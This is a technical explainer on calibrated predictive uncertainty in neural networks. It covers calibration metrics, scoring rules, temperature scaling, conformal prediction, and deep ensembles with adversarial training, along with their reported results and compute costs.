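# Cheap methods for calibrated predictive uncertainty in neural networks, compared with ensembles and adversarial training

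## What calibrated uncertainty is and how it is measured

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as retina scans into healthy and diseased, assigns a probability to every possible class. These probabilities are its predictive distribution for the input. Researchers on predictive uncertainty study whether the probabilities match actual outcomes, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The method with the best reputation, the deep ensemble, trains several networks independently and averages their predictions, which multiplies the computation by the number of networks. Researchers have since looked for methods that need less computation, and judging those methods requires a few definitions and metrics.

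The first property anyone wants is calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the retina classifier as their example: among the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should turn out diseased. This matters even when the top answer stays the same. A doctor would treat a 0.1% chance of disease differently from a 30% chance, although the classifier's best guess is "healthy" both times. Formally, if a network gives its top answer Ŷ with confidence P̂, and Y is the true answer, perfect calibration means

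P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Ordinary training does not reliably produce this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the confidence up. In one of their runs the test error fell from 29% to 27% over the same stretch of training in which the probabilities got worse. (Newer architectures are often better calibrated from the start, so the size of the problem varies.)

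Another problem is that the network's design forces its probabilities to sum to one. If a squashed bug covers the digit, a postcode reader still divides 100% among the ten digits, because it has no output for "none of the above".

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. A commuter who has taken the same bus for ten years still cannot say whether tomorrow's ride will take 20 minutes or 26. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Someone who moved to town yesterday does not know whether the ride takes 10 minutes or 40, but a week of rides removes most of that uncertainty.

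The line between the two depends on the model, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. If the commuter has a live traffic feed, part of the noise becomes predictable.

A single predictive distribution mixes both kinds of uncertainty. A 50/50 split between "cat" and "dog" could come from a blurred photograph or from an animal that never appeared in training. Telling these cases apart requires predictions from more than one setting of the network's weights.

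### The Bayesian average

The textbook way to use many weight settings is to average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y a possible answer, D the training data and w the network's weights. p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network assigns to y when its weights are w. p(w | D) is the posterior over parameters, which assigns more probability to weights that fit the data well and were plausible before training. It follows from Bayes' rule: p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(w) is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen before training. The left-hand side is therefore a weighted average of the predictions of every possible network with the same architecture. If the plausible networks make different predictions for an input, those differences spread out the average, which is how it includes epistemic uncertainty.

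Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. It has one dimension per weight, so millions for a modest image classifier and billions for a language model. No formula solves it, because the network's output depends on its weights in a nonlinear way. Evaluating it on a grid is also infeasible, since even two values per weight would give 2^1,000,000 points for a network with a million weights. The denominator p(D) is an integral over the same space, so it poses the same problem. Practitioners therefore approximate, and Rudner and Toner point out that any guarantee attached to exact Bayesian inference then no longer holds.

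The usual approximation replaces the integral with an average over M weight settings, or members:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

Most of the methods compared later differ mainly in how they obtain the wₘ. Some skip the sampling and compute the average in closed form for a simplified posterior.

The standard tool for measuring disagreement among ensemble members is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one answer and largest when it splits the probability evenly. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the answer and the weights.

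Suppose an ensemble has two members and predicts two classes. If both members output (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 0.693 (natural logarithms), all of it aleatoric. If one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 0.693, but each member's entropy is only 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 is epistemic. This split is a convention, and Gillis and Trappenberg report criticism that it can understate the epistemic part when there are few members.

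### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated distribution based on the actual outcome. The rule should be proper, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define to mean that if the outcome follows the distribution Q, stating Q gives an expected penalty no higher than stating any other distribution P. The rule is strictly proper if only Q minimizes the expected penalty, so a forecaster who believes Q does best only by stating Q.

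Some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the penalty is the absolute gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). An honest forecast of 0.7 then has an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of certain rain has only 0.30. If the penalty is the squared gap instead, the honest forecast does better, averaging 0.21 against 0.30. This squared penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome. It dates from work on weather forecasting in 1950. With more than two classes, papers usually sum the squared gaps over the classes, which changes the scale.

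The other common rule is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability assigned to the true answer. Most classifiers also minimise it as their training loss. Both scores are strictly proper, and lower is better for both, but NLL penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Assigning 0.001 to the true answer gives an NLL of 6.9, and assigning 0.0001 gives 9.2, with no upper limit, while the two-class Brier score barely rises from 0.998. A few confident errors can therefore dominate a test set's NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so a table in which one method has the better NLL and another the better Brier score may still be correct.

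Measuring calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can be calibrated and still useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is lower (0.09 against 0.21), as is his NLL (0.33 against 0.61), and lower is better for both.

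The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that a proper score is exactly the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. For the Brier score, the calibration loss is the average of (f − C)² and the refinement loss is the average of C(1 − C), where f is the stated probability and C is the frequency of the event among all cases with that stated probability. The first forecaster scores 0 + 0.21 and the second 0 + 0.09. They differ only in refinement, which a pure calibration metric leaves out, so there is good reason to distrust any comparison that reports calibration error alone.

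### Expected calibration error

Papers report it constantly all the same, usually as expected calibration error (ECE). The recipe is to sort the test predictions into bins by their confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy of bin m − confidence of bin m|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the first group and 0 for the second. Each group holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. ECE usually uses only the top answer's probability, so it doesn't measure how the network divides the remaining probability among the other answers.

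ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 70 of the predictions at 0.6 in the example were right instead, the network would be overconfident by 0.1 in one group and underconfident by 0.1 in the other, and ECE would be 0.1. But if both groups were put in one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, and ECE would be zero. Very narrow bins make ECE too high. If every bin holds a single prediction with confidence around 0.6, each gap is about 0.4 or 0.6, and a perfectly calibrated network gets an ECE of about 0.48 from noise alone. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the usual estimate as biased upwards.

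In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) works out this trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities, where calibration error is defined in a related but different way. By his formula, with 5,000 test points and a miscalibration that swings back and forth 50 times across the scale, the test can use at most 303 bins and still meet its reliability target.

Better estimators help, up to a point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no estimator of the squared version of ECE can be accurate for every possible data distribution, however large the test set. The paper also proposes an estimator that doesn't use bins. It sorts the test predictions by stated probability, multiplies each prediction's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The result is close to the true value when the relationship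 between stated probability and error is reasonably smooth, which is probably the case for most trained classifiers.

How much the choice of bins affects ECE depends on how the confidences are spread out. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) covers a bad case, in which the language model GPT-5.2's confidence figures for its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, pile up on a few values such as 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 then shifts ECE by up to about 13% of its value. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that ECE changed only slightly for most methods between 20 and 50 bins, and that the ranking of methods was stable. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the bins match, but a large gap between two methods in the same table usually reflects a real difference.

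### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All of these metrics describe a test set as a whole, and test sets usually resemble the training data. For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from training, researchers check something simpler, whether the network's uncertainty rises. They mix familiar and OOD inputs, compute an uncertainty score for each (such as the entropy of the prediction or one minus the top probability), and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is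 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Good calibration on familiar data also doesn't guarantee good detection of unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) ran six algorithms on three synthetic datasets and found all of them reasonably well calibrated, but none of the deep-learning methods, including ensembles, became consistently more uncertain away from the training data. Three toy datasets are weak evidence about large networks, and the researchers warn against generalising, but the result is enough to show that a calibrated model isn't necessarily safe on new inputs.

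### Corrections that change only the outputs

The cheapest fixes leave the trained network alone and adjust its outputs. They give no distribution over parameters.

Temperature scaling is the most popular calibration method. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. This never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits with that property.

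One chooses T by minimising the NLL on labelled examples held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number. With temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of their CIFAR-100 network from 16.53% to 1.26%, measured with 15 bins. A more flexible correction, which fitted a full matrix of about 10,000 coefficients to 5,000 images, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because the best T is then zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any T below 1 when the held-out set is small.

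The main limitation of temperature scaling is that it uses the same T for every input. An image unlike anything in training still gets a confidence of 0.67 if its logits are (4, 2, 0). Gillis and Trappenberg credit the method with better calibration only on familiar data, and warn that the network can remain confidently wrong under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Temperature scaling is still the baseline that any method that needs more computation should beat, and it can narrow the measured lead of ensembles over single networks.

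Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, or with an interval when the target is a number. The user picks an error rate α and supplies labelled calibration examples. The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the underlying model. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test points does not change their joint distribution. Distribution shift violates this condition, and Rudner and Toner add that users often cannot tell when a shift has happened. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so sets built for 90% coverage may contain the true answer in nearly every easy case but in far fewer than 90% of the hard ones.

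## The deep ensemble recipe with adversarial training, and its results

Unlike temperature scaling and conformal prediction, deep ensembles require extra training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which they released in December 2016 and presented in final form at NIPS, a machine learning conference, a year later. They intended it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and required substantial changes to ordinary training code.

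The first version of "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" combined a proper scoring rule as the loss, adversarial training to smooth the predictions, and an ensemble. The final version describes adversarial training as optional, which the paper's experiments support.

### The algorithm

1. Give M networks with the same architecture different random starting weights. The usual choice is M = 5.
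2. For each network separately, draw a random batch of training examples (x, y).
3. Turn each example into an adversarial example, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w, x, y)), where ℓ is the loss, w the network's current weights and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input.
4. Update the weights to reduce the summed loss ℓ(w, x, y) + ℓ(w, x′, y), then go back to step 2 until training ends.
5. To make a prediction, run the input through all M networks and average their predictive distributions with equal weights.

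The networks exchange nothing during training, so they can train at the same time on separate machines.

The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, which the usual classifier loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), already is. Regression networks, which predict a number, usually train on the squared error and output a single value, with no indication of how far off it might be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead used a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), following a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend. Together the two outputs define a Gaussian distribution for the answer, and the loss is its NLL:

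ℓ = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2. Without its constant term, the loss is 2.00 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Over many similar inputs, training therefore pushes the predicted variance towards the typical squared error.

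Every network trains on the full dataset. Older ensembles, such as random forests, often use bagging to make their members differ. Bagging trains each member on a bootstrap sample, which is n examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of n. For large n, this sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Neural networks generally do better with more data, and they already differ because they start from different weights and see the data in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this randomness sufficient.

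### The adversarial step

The formula in step 3 is the fast gradient sign method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a fast way to find inputs that a network misclassifies. If the input changes by a small amount η, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of η and the gradient ∇ₓℓ. When no component of η may be larger than ε, this product is greatest if every component has size ε and the same sign as the matching component of the gradient. For example, an input of (0.40, 0.70) with a gradient of (−3.0, 0.2) and ε = 0.01 becomes (0.39, 0.71), because only the signs of the gradient matter. In the ensemble recipe, ε is 1% of the range that each input feature covers in the training data.

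Such small changes can have a large effect because a network has many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose output is the dot product of its weights and its input. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. For an image of 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.01 and every weight of size 0.1, the worst-case shift is 0.78. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only 0.028.

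Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced this only to 86.2%, while adversarial training of a larger network of the same kind reduced it to 17.9%.

A network can assign 99% probability to the right label at a training example and a very different probability a short distance away. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used adversarial training to smooth the predictive distribution by raising the probability of the right label in a small neighbourhood of every training example. Doing this thoroughly would mean training on every combination of small upward and downward shifts to the features. An input with D features has 2^D such combinations, which is too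 many for an image. A single random combination might not raise the loss, so they used the gradient to choose the one expected to raise it most.

This argument is incomplete because no proof covers the sum of the two losses, even though the NLL at the original example is a proper score. The adversarial example x′ also keeps the label of x even where the true label probabilities have changed, and smoother predictions are not necessarily calibrated. The case for adversarial training therefore rested on experiments.

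There was also a way to smooth predictions without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the small change r that most alters the network's own predictive distribution:

r = argmax KL[ p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x + r, w) ], with the length of r at most ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Virtual adversarial training pulls the prediction at x + r towards the current prediction at x, even if the prediction at x is wrong, whereas ordinary adversarial training pulls the prediction at x + r towards the label. The KL term needs no labels, so virtual adversarial training also works on unlabelled data.

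Finding r takes more work than the fast gradient sign method, because the divergence is at its minimum when r = 0, so its gradient there is zero. Miyato and colleagues instead approximate the direction of greatest curvature, using one extra gradient computation. In their tests on two toy problems with 16 training points each, adversarial and virtual adversarial training produced the intended class boundary on both problems, while random perturbation did so on only one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested virtual adversarial training as an option for uncertainty estimation when some data lack labels, but they did not test it.

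Earlier results gave some reason to expect that adversarial training would improve an ensemble. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to cut a network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Without adversarial training, their ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples aimed at it, so averaging alone gave almost no protection. However, they used ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 25 times the setting in the ensemble recipe. Their adversarially trained network was also still 81.4% confident on average when it misclassified an adversarial example, which is a poor sign for calibration.

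### Combining the networks' predictions

For classification, step 5 is a plain average of probabilities. For regression, the average of M Gaussians is a mixture, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)²

The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict means of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 1.6, each with a variance of 0.25. The combined mean is 2.0. The squared distances from it are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.08. The total variance is therefore 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33, of which 0.08 comes from disagreement between the networks.

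A common shortcut was to train the networks on squared error and use only the variance of their predictions as the predictive variance. In this example, the 80% interval would run from 1.64 to 2.36 instead of 1.26 to 2.74. If the Gaussian with variance 0.33 were correct, the narrower interval would contain the outcome only about 47% of the time.

The shortcut did even worse on real data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it with five networks on a dataset for predicting a song's release year, and the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals were about a fifth as wide as they should have been. With networks that output their own variance, the observed coverage was close to the stated coverage at every level from 10% to 90%.

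Replacing the mixture with one Gaussian is reasonable when the networks' means are close together. If half the networks predicted 0 and half predicted 10, all with small variances, the combined Gaussian would be centred on 5, where every network assigns little probability.

### Results of the full comparison

The regression tests used ten standard datasets and small networks with one hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with published results for two approximate Bayesian methods, probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off. The ensemble had the lowest NLL on eight of the ten datasets. On the energy dataset it scored 1.38, against 1.99 for dropout and 2.04 for probabilistic backpropagation. On the naval propulsion dataset it scored −5.63, against −3.80 for dropout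 and −3.73 for probabilistic backpropagation. The NLL of a continuous quantity can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. Dropout was ahead on the other two datasets, but by at most 0.02, well within the error bars.

Much of that lead came from the learned variance. A single network trained the same way scored 1.61 on energy and −5.65 on naval propulsion, beating dropout on both without any averaging. The single network did worse than dropout on the Boston housing and concrete datasets, but averaging five networks closed the gap.

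Dropout's point predictions had a lower root-mean-square error than the ensemble's on eight of the ten datasets, although many of the differences were within the error bars. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the ensemble's higher error to training on the NLL instead of the squared error.

ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was a much larger test. The networks used the Inception architecture, a standard image classifier at the time.

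| Networks in the ensemble | Error of the top answer | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17% | 0.959 |
| 5 | 19.10% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.68% | 0.789 |

Going from one network to five gave about 88% of the total improvement in both columns, which makes five a sensible default. Adding the second network lowered the NLL to 0.867, which was more than half of the total gain. The comparison did not include a temperature-scaled single network, so the table does not show how much of the NLL improvement temperature scaling could have matched with less compute.

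To test how networks handle unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained them on MNIST digits and then gave them images from NotMNIST, which contains letters in the same format. Any digit is a wrong answer for a letter, so the networks can do no better than spread the probability evenly. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its predictions rose quickly on letters and stayed low on digits. The entropy of dropout's predictions on letters rose more slowly, and many of them still had an entropy near zero, which means almost complete certainty. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

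They then mixed digits and letters and measured accuracy only on inputs where the confidence exceeded a threshold, which imitates a system that hands uncertain cases to a person. Dropout's accuracy remained low even at high thresholds, because it assigned high confidence to many letters. The ensemble was much more accurate. Ensembles trained on house numbers were also more uncertain on photographs of objects, and those trained only on ImageNet's dogs were more uncertain on its other pictures. These results are encouraging, but Grefsrud and colleagues' toy datasets showed that an ensemble's uncertainty does not always rise away from the training data. NotMNIST letters are also a fairly easy case, because they look very different from digits.

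### What the adversarial step contributed

The strongest evidence for adversarial training came from MNIST, where it improved accuracy, NLL and Brier score at every ensemble size that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried. It also worked better than shifting the inputs in a random direction. Two other architectures gave similar results. Uncertainty on the NotMNIST letters also rose slightly faster with ensemble size when the networks were trained on adversarial examples.

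On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, but the gain shrank as the ensemble grew, and the larger ensembles gave the best predictions. The researchers thought adversarial training might have little effect on the boundary between classes that are already far apart, but they did not test this explanation.

In regression there was no overall gain. The table gives the NLL on seven of the datasets, where lower is better.

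| Dataset | One network | One network with adversarial training | Five networks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.11 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Most of the changes from adversarial training are tiny, and even the gain on energy is smaller than its error bar. On naval propulsion, however, adversarial training raised NLL by 1.57, far more than the error bar. This means that the geometric mean of the density the network assigned to the true values fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Averaging five networks improved every row except naval propulsion, where it made almost no difference.

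The ensembles that beat dropout in the regression comparison did not use adversarial training. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that adding it to five networks gave very similar results, with overlapping error bars, but they do not include the numbers. It is therefore unclear how averaging made up for the damage on naval propulsion. They did not try adversarial training on ImageNet because they lacked the computing power, so their largest experiment is evidence only for ensembles.

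In the NIPS reviews of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), one referee called adversarial training the weakest part of the paper, and still held that view after raising the paper's overall score. The referee asked why smoother predictions should be better calibrated, and why the step helped with images but not with regression. The referee also wanted a comparison with ordinary data augmentation, such as random crops, which takes less compute and is already common practice. This request was reasonable, because the random-direction baseline shows only that the adversarial direction beats noise, not that adversarial examples beat ordinary augmentation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe such augmentation as complementary, but they did not run the comparison.

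Another referee objected that the paper did not discuss running time. Its graphs compared the number of dropout samples with the number of networks, although a dropout sample takes one pass through a trained network and an ensemble member takes a whole training run. The same referee acknowledged that small ensembles still beat dropout with more samples. A further complaint was that the method had no mathematical framework or guarantees, which left open why it worked so well.

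### Why separately trained networks help

Part of an ensemble's benefit comes simply from averaging its members' predictions. Because −log is convex, the ensemble's NLL can never be higher than the average NLL of its members. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true answer, their NLLs are 0.105 and 2.303, an average of 1.204, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of only 0.693. Averaging changes nothing if the members always make the same prediction, so a good ensemble needs networks that are individually accurate but make different mistakes.

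Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, set adversarial training aside and studied where these differences come from. They hypothesized that different random starts lead to different modes, or regions of low loss in weight space, whereas most approximate Bayesian methods explore only one. To test this, they compared the networks' predictions, because networks with very different weights can still compute the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, for instance, changes the weights but not the outputs.

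They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They produced further weight settings from a single run by saving the weights at various points during training, moving in random directions from the final weights, applying dropout, or sampling from a Gaussian fitted to the weights of recent training steps. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the predictions of five weight settings from the same source disagreed on SVHN house numbers, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for these networks. Up to a constant factor, this divergence is the epistemic part of the entropy split.

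| Source of the weight settings | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed about two and a half times as much as the best alternative from a single run. Making networks worse can also make them disagree more, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy. Independent runs combined the two better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their advantage grew with harder problems and stronger networks. This fits the poor results of single-mode methods under distribution shift, since averaging near-copies of an overconfident network leaves the average overconfident. Sampling around each ensemble member still helped somewhat, so exploring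 one mode well complements exploring several.

The experiment used samples taken around one finished run as stand-ins for approximate Bayesian methods, but a method that learns its distribution throughout training might behave differently. It is also better to think of modes as different functions than as isolated valleys. The loss is high on the straight line between two independently trained networks, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which it stays low. The predictions change along these paths even though the loss hardly does.

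The starting weights and the order of the data both contribute to the differences between ensemble members, but Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights matter more. One likely reason is that runs become tied to one region of weight space early in training, an earlier finding that *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes. If two copies of a network split after that point and see the data in different orders, the loss stays low on the straight line between their final weights. An ensemble whose members share the early part of training may therefore lose much of its diversity.

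These findings also changed how researchers interpret the method. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had called it non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model is correct and accounts only for uncertainty about which one, while an ensemble combines models and can do better when none is correct. Later researchers have treated the members as samples from several modes of the posterior over parameters, which would make the ensemble a rough estimate of the Bayesian average. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods that explore several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, although they also rate some single-network methods highly for detecting OOD inputs.

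Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more recent explanation that does not rely on modes. They asked how much of the epistemic uncertainty comes from the particular training data and how much from randomness in training. They made several versions of a dataset by giving its examples random weights, a form of the bootstrap, and trained several networks on each version with different random seeds. Networks trained on the same version can differ only because of training randomness. To measure the effect of the data, they averaged the networks within each version and compared the averages across versions. The two parts add up exactly to the total epistemic uncertainty of all the networks.

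An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one version of the data, so it can capture only the part of the uncertainty due to randomness in training. That part was the larger one in all four tests, which covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions and news articles. The part due to the data was 0.21 (CIFAR-10) to 0.55 (skin lesions) times as large. The ensemble's own estimate was 83% to 94% of the training part, and the two ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order.

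As a rough estimate from these figures, the ensemble captured about 78% of the total on CIFAR-10 (0.94 / 1.21) but only about 54% on the skin lesions (0.83 / 1.55). The choice of data plausibly matters more for the skin lesions because that dataset has just 900 training images. An ensemble trained on a small dataset may therefore understate its epistemic uncertainty considerably, even though it still ranks the inputs well.

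The link to Bayesian uncertainty is less well supported than these measurements. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap total approaches the true Bayesian quantity as the dataset grows, but the proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the data determine its parameters uniquely. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The second is a particular problem for deep ensembles, because if the data determined the parameters uniquely and training always found them, different random seeds would give the same network, and there would be no training randomness for a deep ensemble to measure.

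## What ensembles and adversarial examples cost, and what later adversarial work found

Ensembling and adversarial training each multiply the compute needed for training, so using both multiplies it by the product of the two factors. This compute can be counted in forward-backward passes. In one pass, the network computes its predictions and loss for a batch, then works backwards to the gradients. An ordinary training step takes one pass.

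The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean input. Backpropagation can compute it in the same pass as the weight gradient, so an efficient training step takes two passes, one on the clean batch and one on the adversarial batch. It takes three if the code discards the weight gradient from the first pass and runs the clean batch again. Stronger attacks repeat the gradient step K times, each time starting from the previous result and staying within ε of the original input. Training with these attacks takes about K + 1 passes, K to find the adversarial example and one to train on it.

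An ensemble of M members then multiplies training, storage and inference by M. Adversarial training adds nothing at inference, because only training uses the adversarial examples. For a network that takes 100 GPU-hours to train, the budget looks like this:

| Training method | Passes per step | One network (GPU-hours) | Five networks (GPU-hours) | Inference with five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
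| Ordinary | 1 | 100 | 500 | 5× |
| One-step adversarial | 2 | 200 | 1,000 | 5× |
| Ten-step adversarial | 11 | 1,100 | 5,500 | 5× |

These figures assume full-size members, the same number of training steps in every row, reuse of the clean pass, and equal compute for every pass. The last assumption makes the ten-step figure somewhat high, because an attack step needs only the gradient for the input. Skipping the gradients for the weights saves roughly a third of a pass, which would lower the figure from 5,500 to about 4,000. Training the members in parallel takes less time but uses the same total compute.

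Measured training times are consistent with this count. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues trained five-network ensembles of image classifiers for *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022). One-step adversarial training took just under twice as long per network as training without it. Without adversarial training, the ensembles took 1.25 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and 14 GPU-hours on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

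For a model that serves many users, the fivefold increase in inference compute can matter more than the extra training compute, because it recurs with every prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested avoiding it through distillation, in which one smaller network is trained to imitate the ensemble's averaged predictions. Distillation requires another training run, and a network that learns only the average loses the disagreement between members, which is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

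### Cheaper adversarial examples

Most work on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training aimed to keep networks accurate under attack, rather than to improve their uncertainty estimates. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation of the input. Their method trains on the same batch several times in a row, so that the perturbation can build up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor. With eight repeats, 80 epochs become 10. Training then takes about as much compute as ordinary training, so a five-member ensemble would take about 500 GPU-hours instead of 1,000 or 5,500. However, repeating each batch too many times before moving on hurts the network's accuracy.

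In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to the single gradient step but started it from a random point within ε of the input. This change made one-step training, which takes about two passes per training step, competitive with training on attacks that need much more computation.

Single-step training can fail abruptly, however. The fast gradient sign method relies on the loss being roughly linear within ε of the input. Training can break this assumption by making the loss low where the single step lands and high elsewhere nearby. The network's accuracy on one-step examples then stays high while its accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, sometimes within one epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. As a remedy, Wong and colleagues tested the network on a small batch of multi-step attacks during training and stopped when accuracy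 on them dropped.

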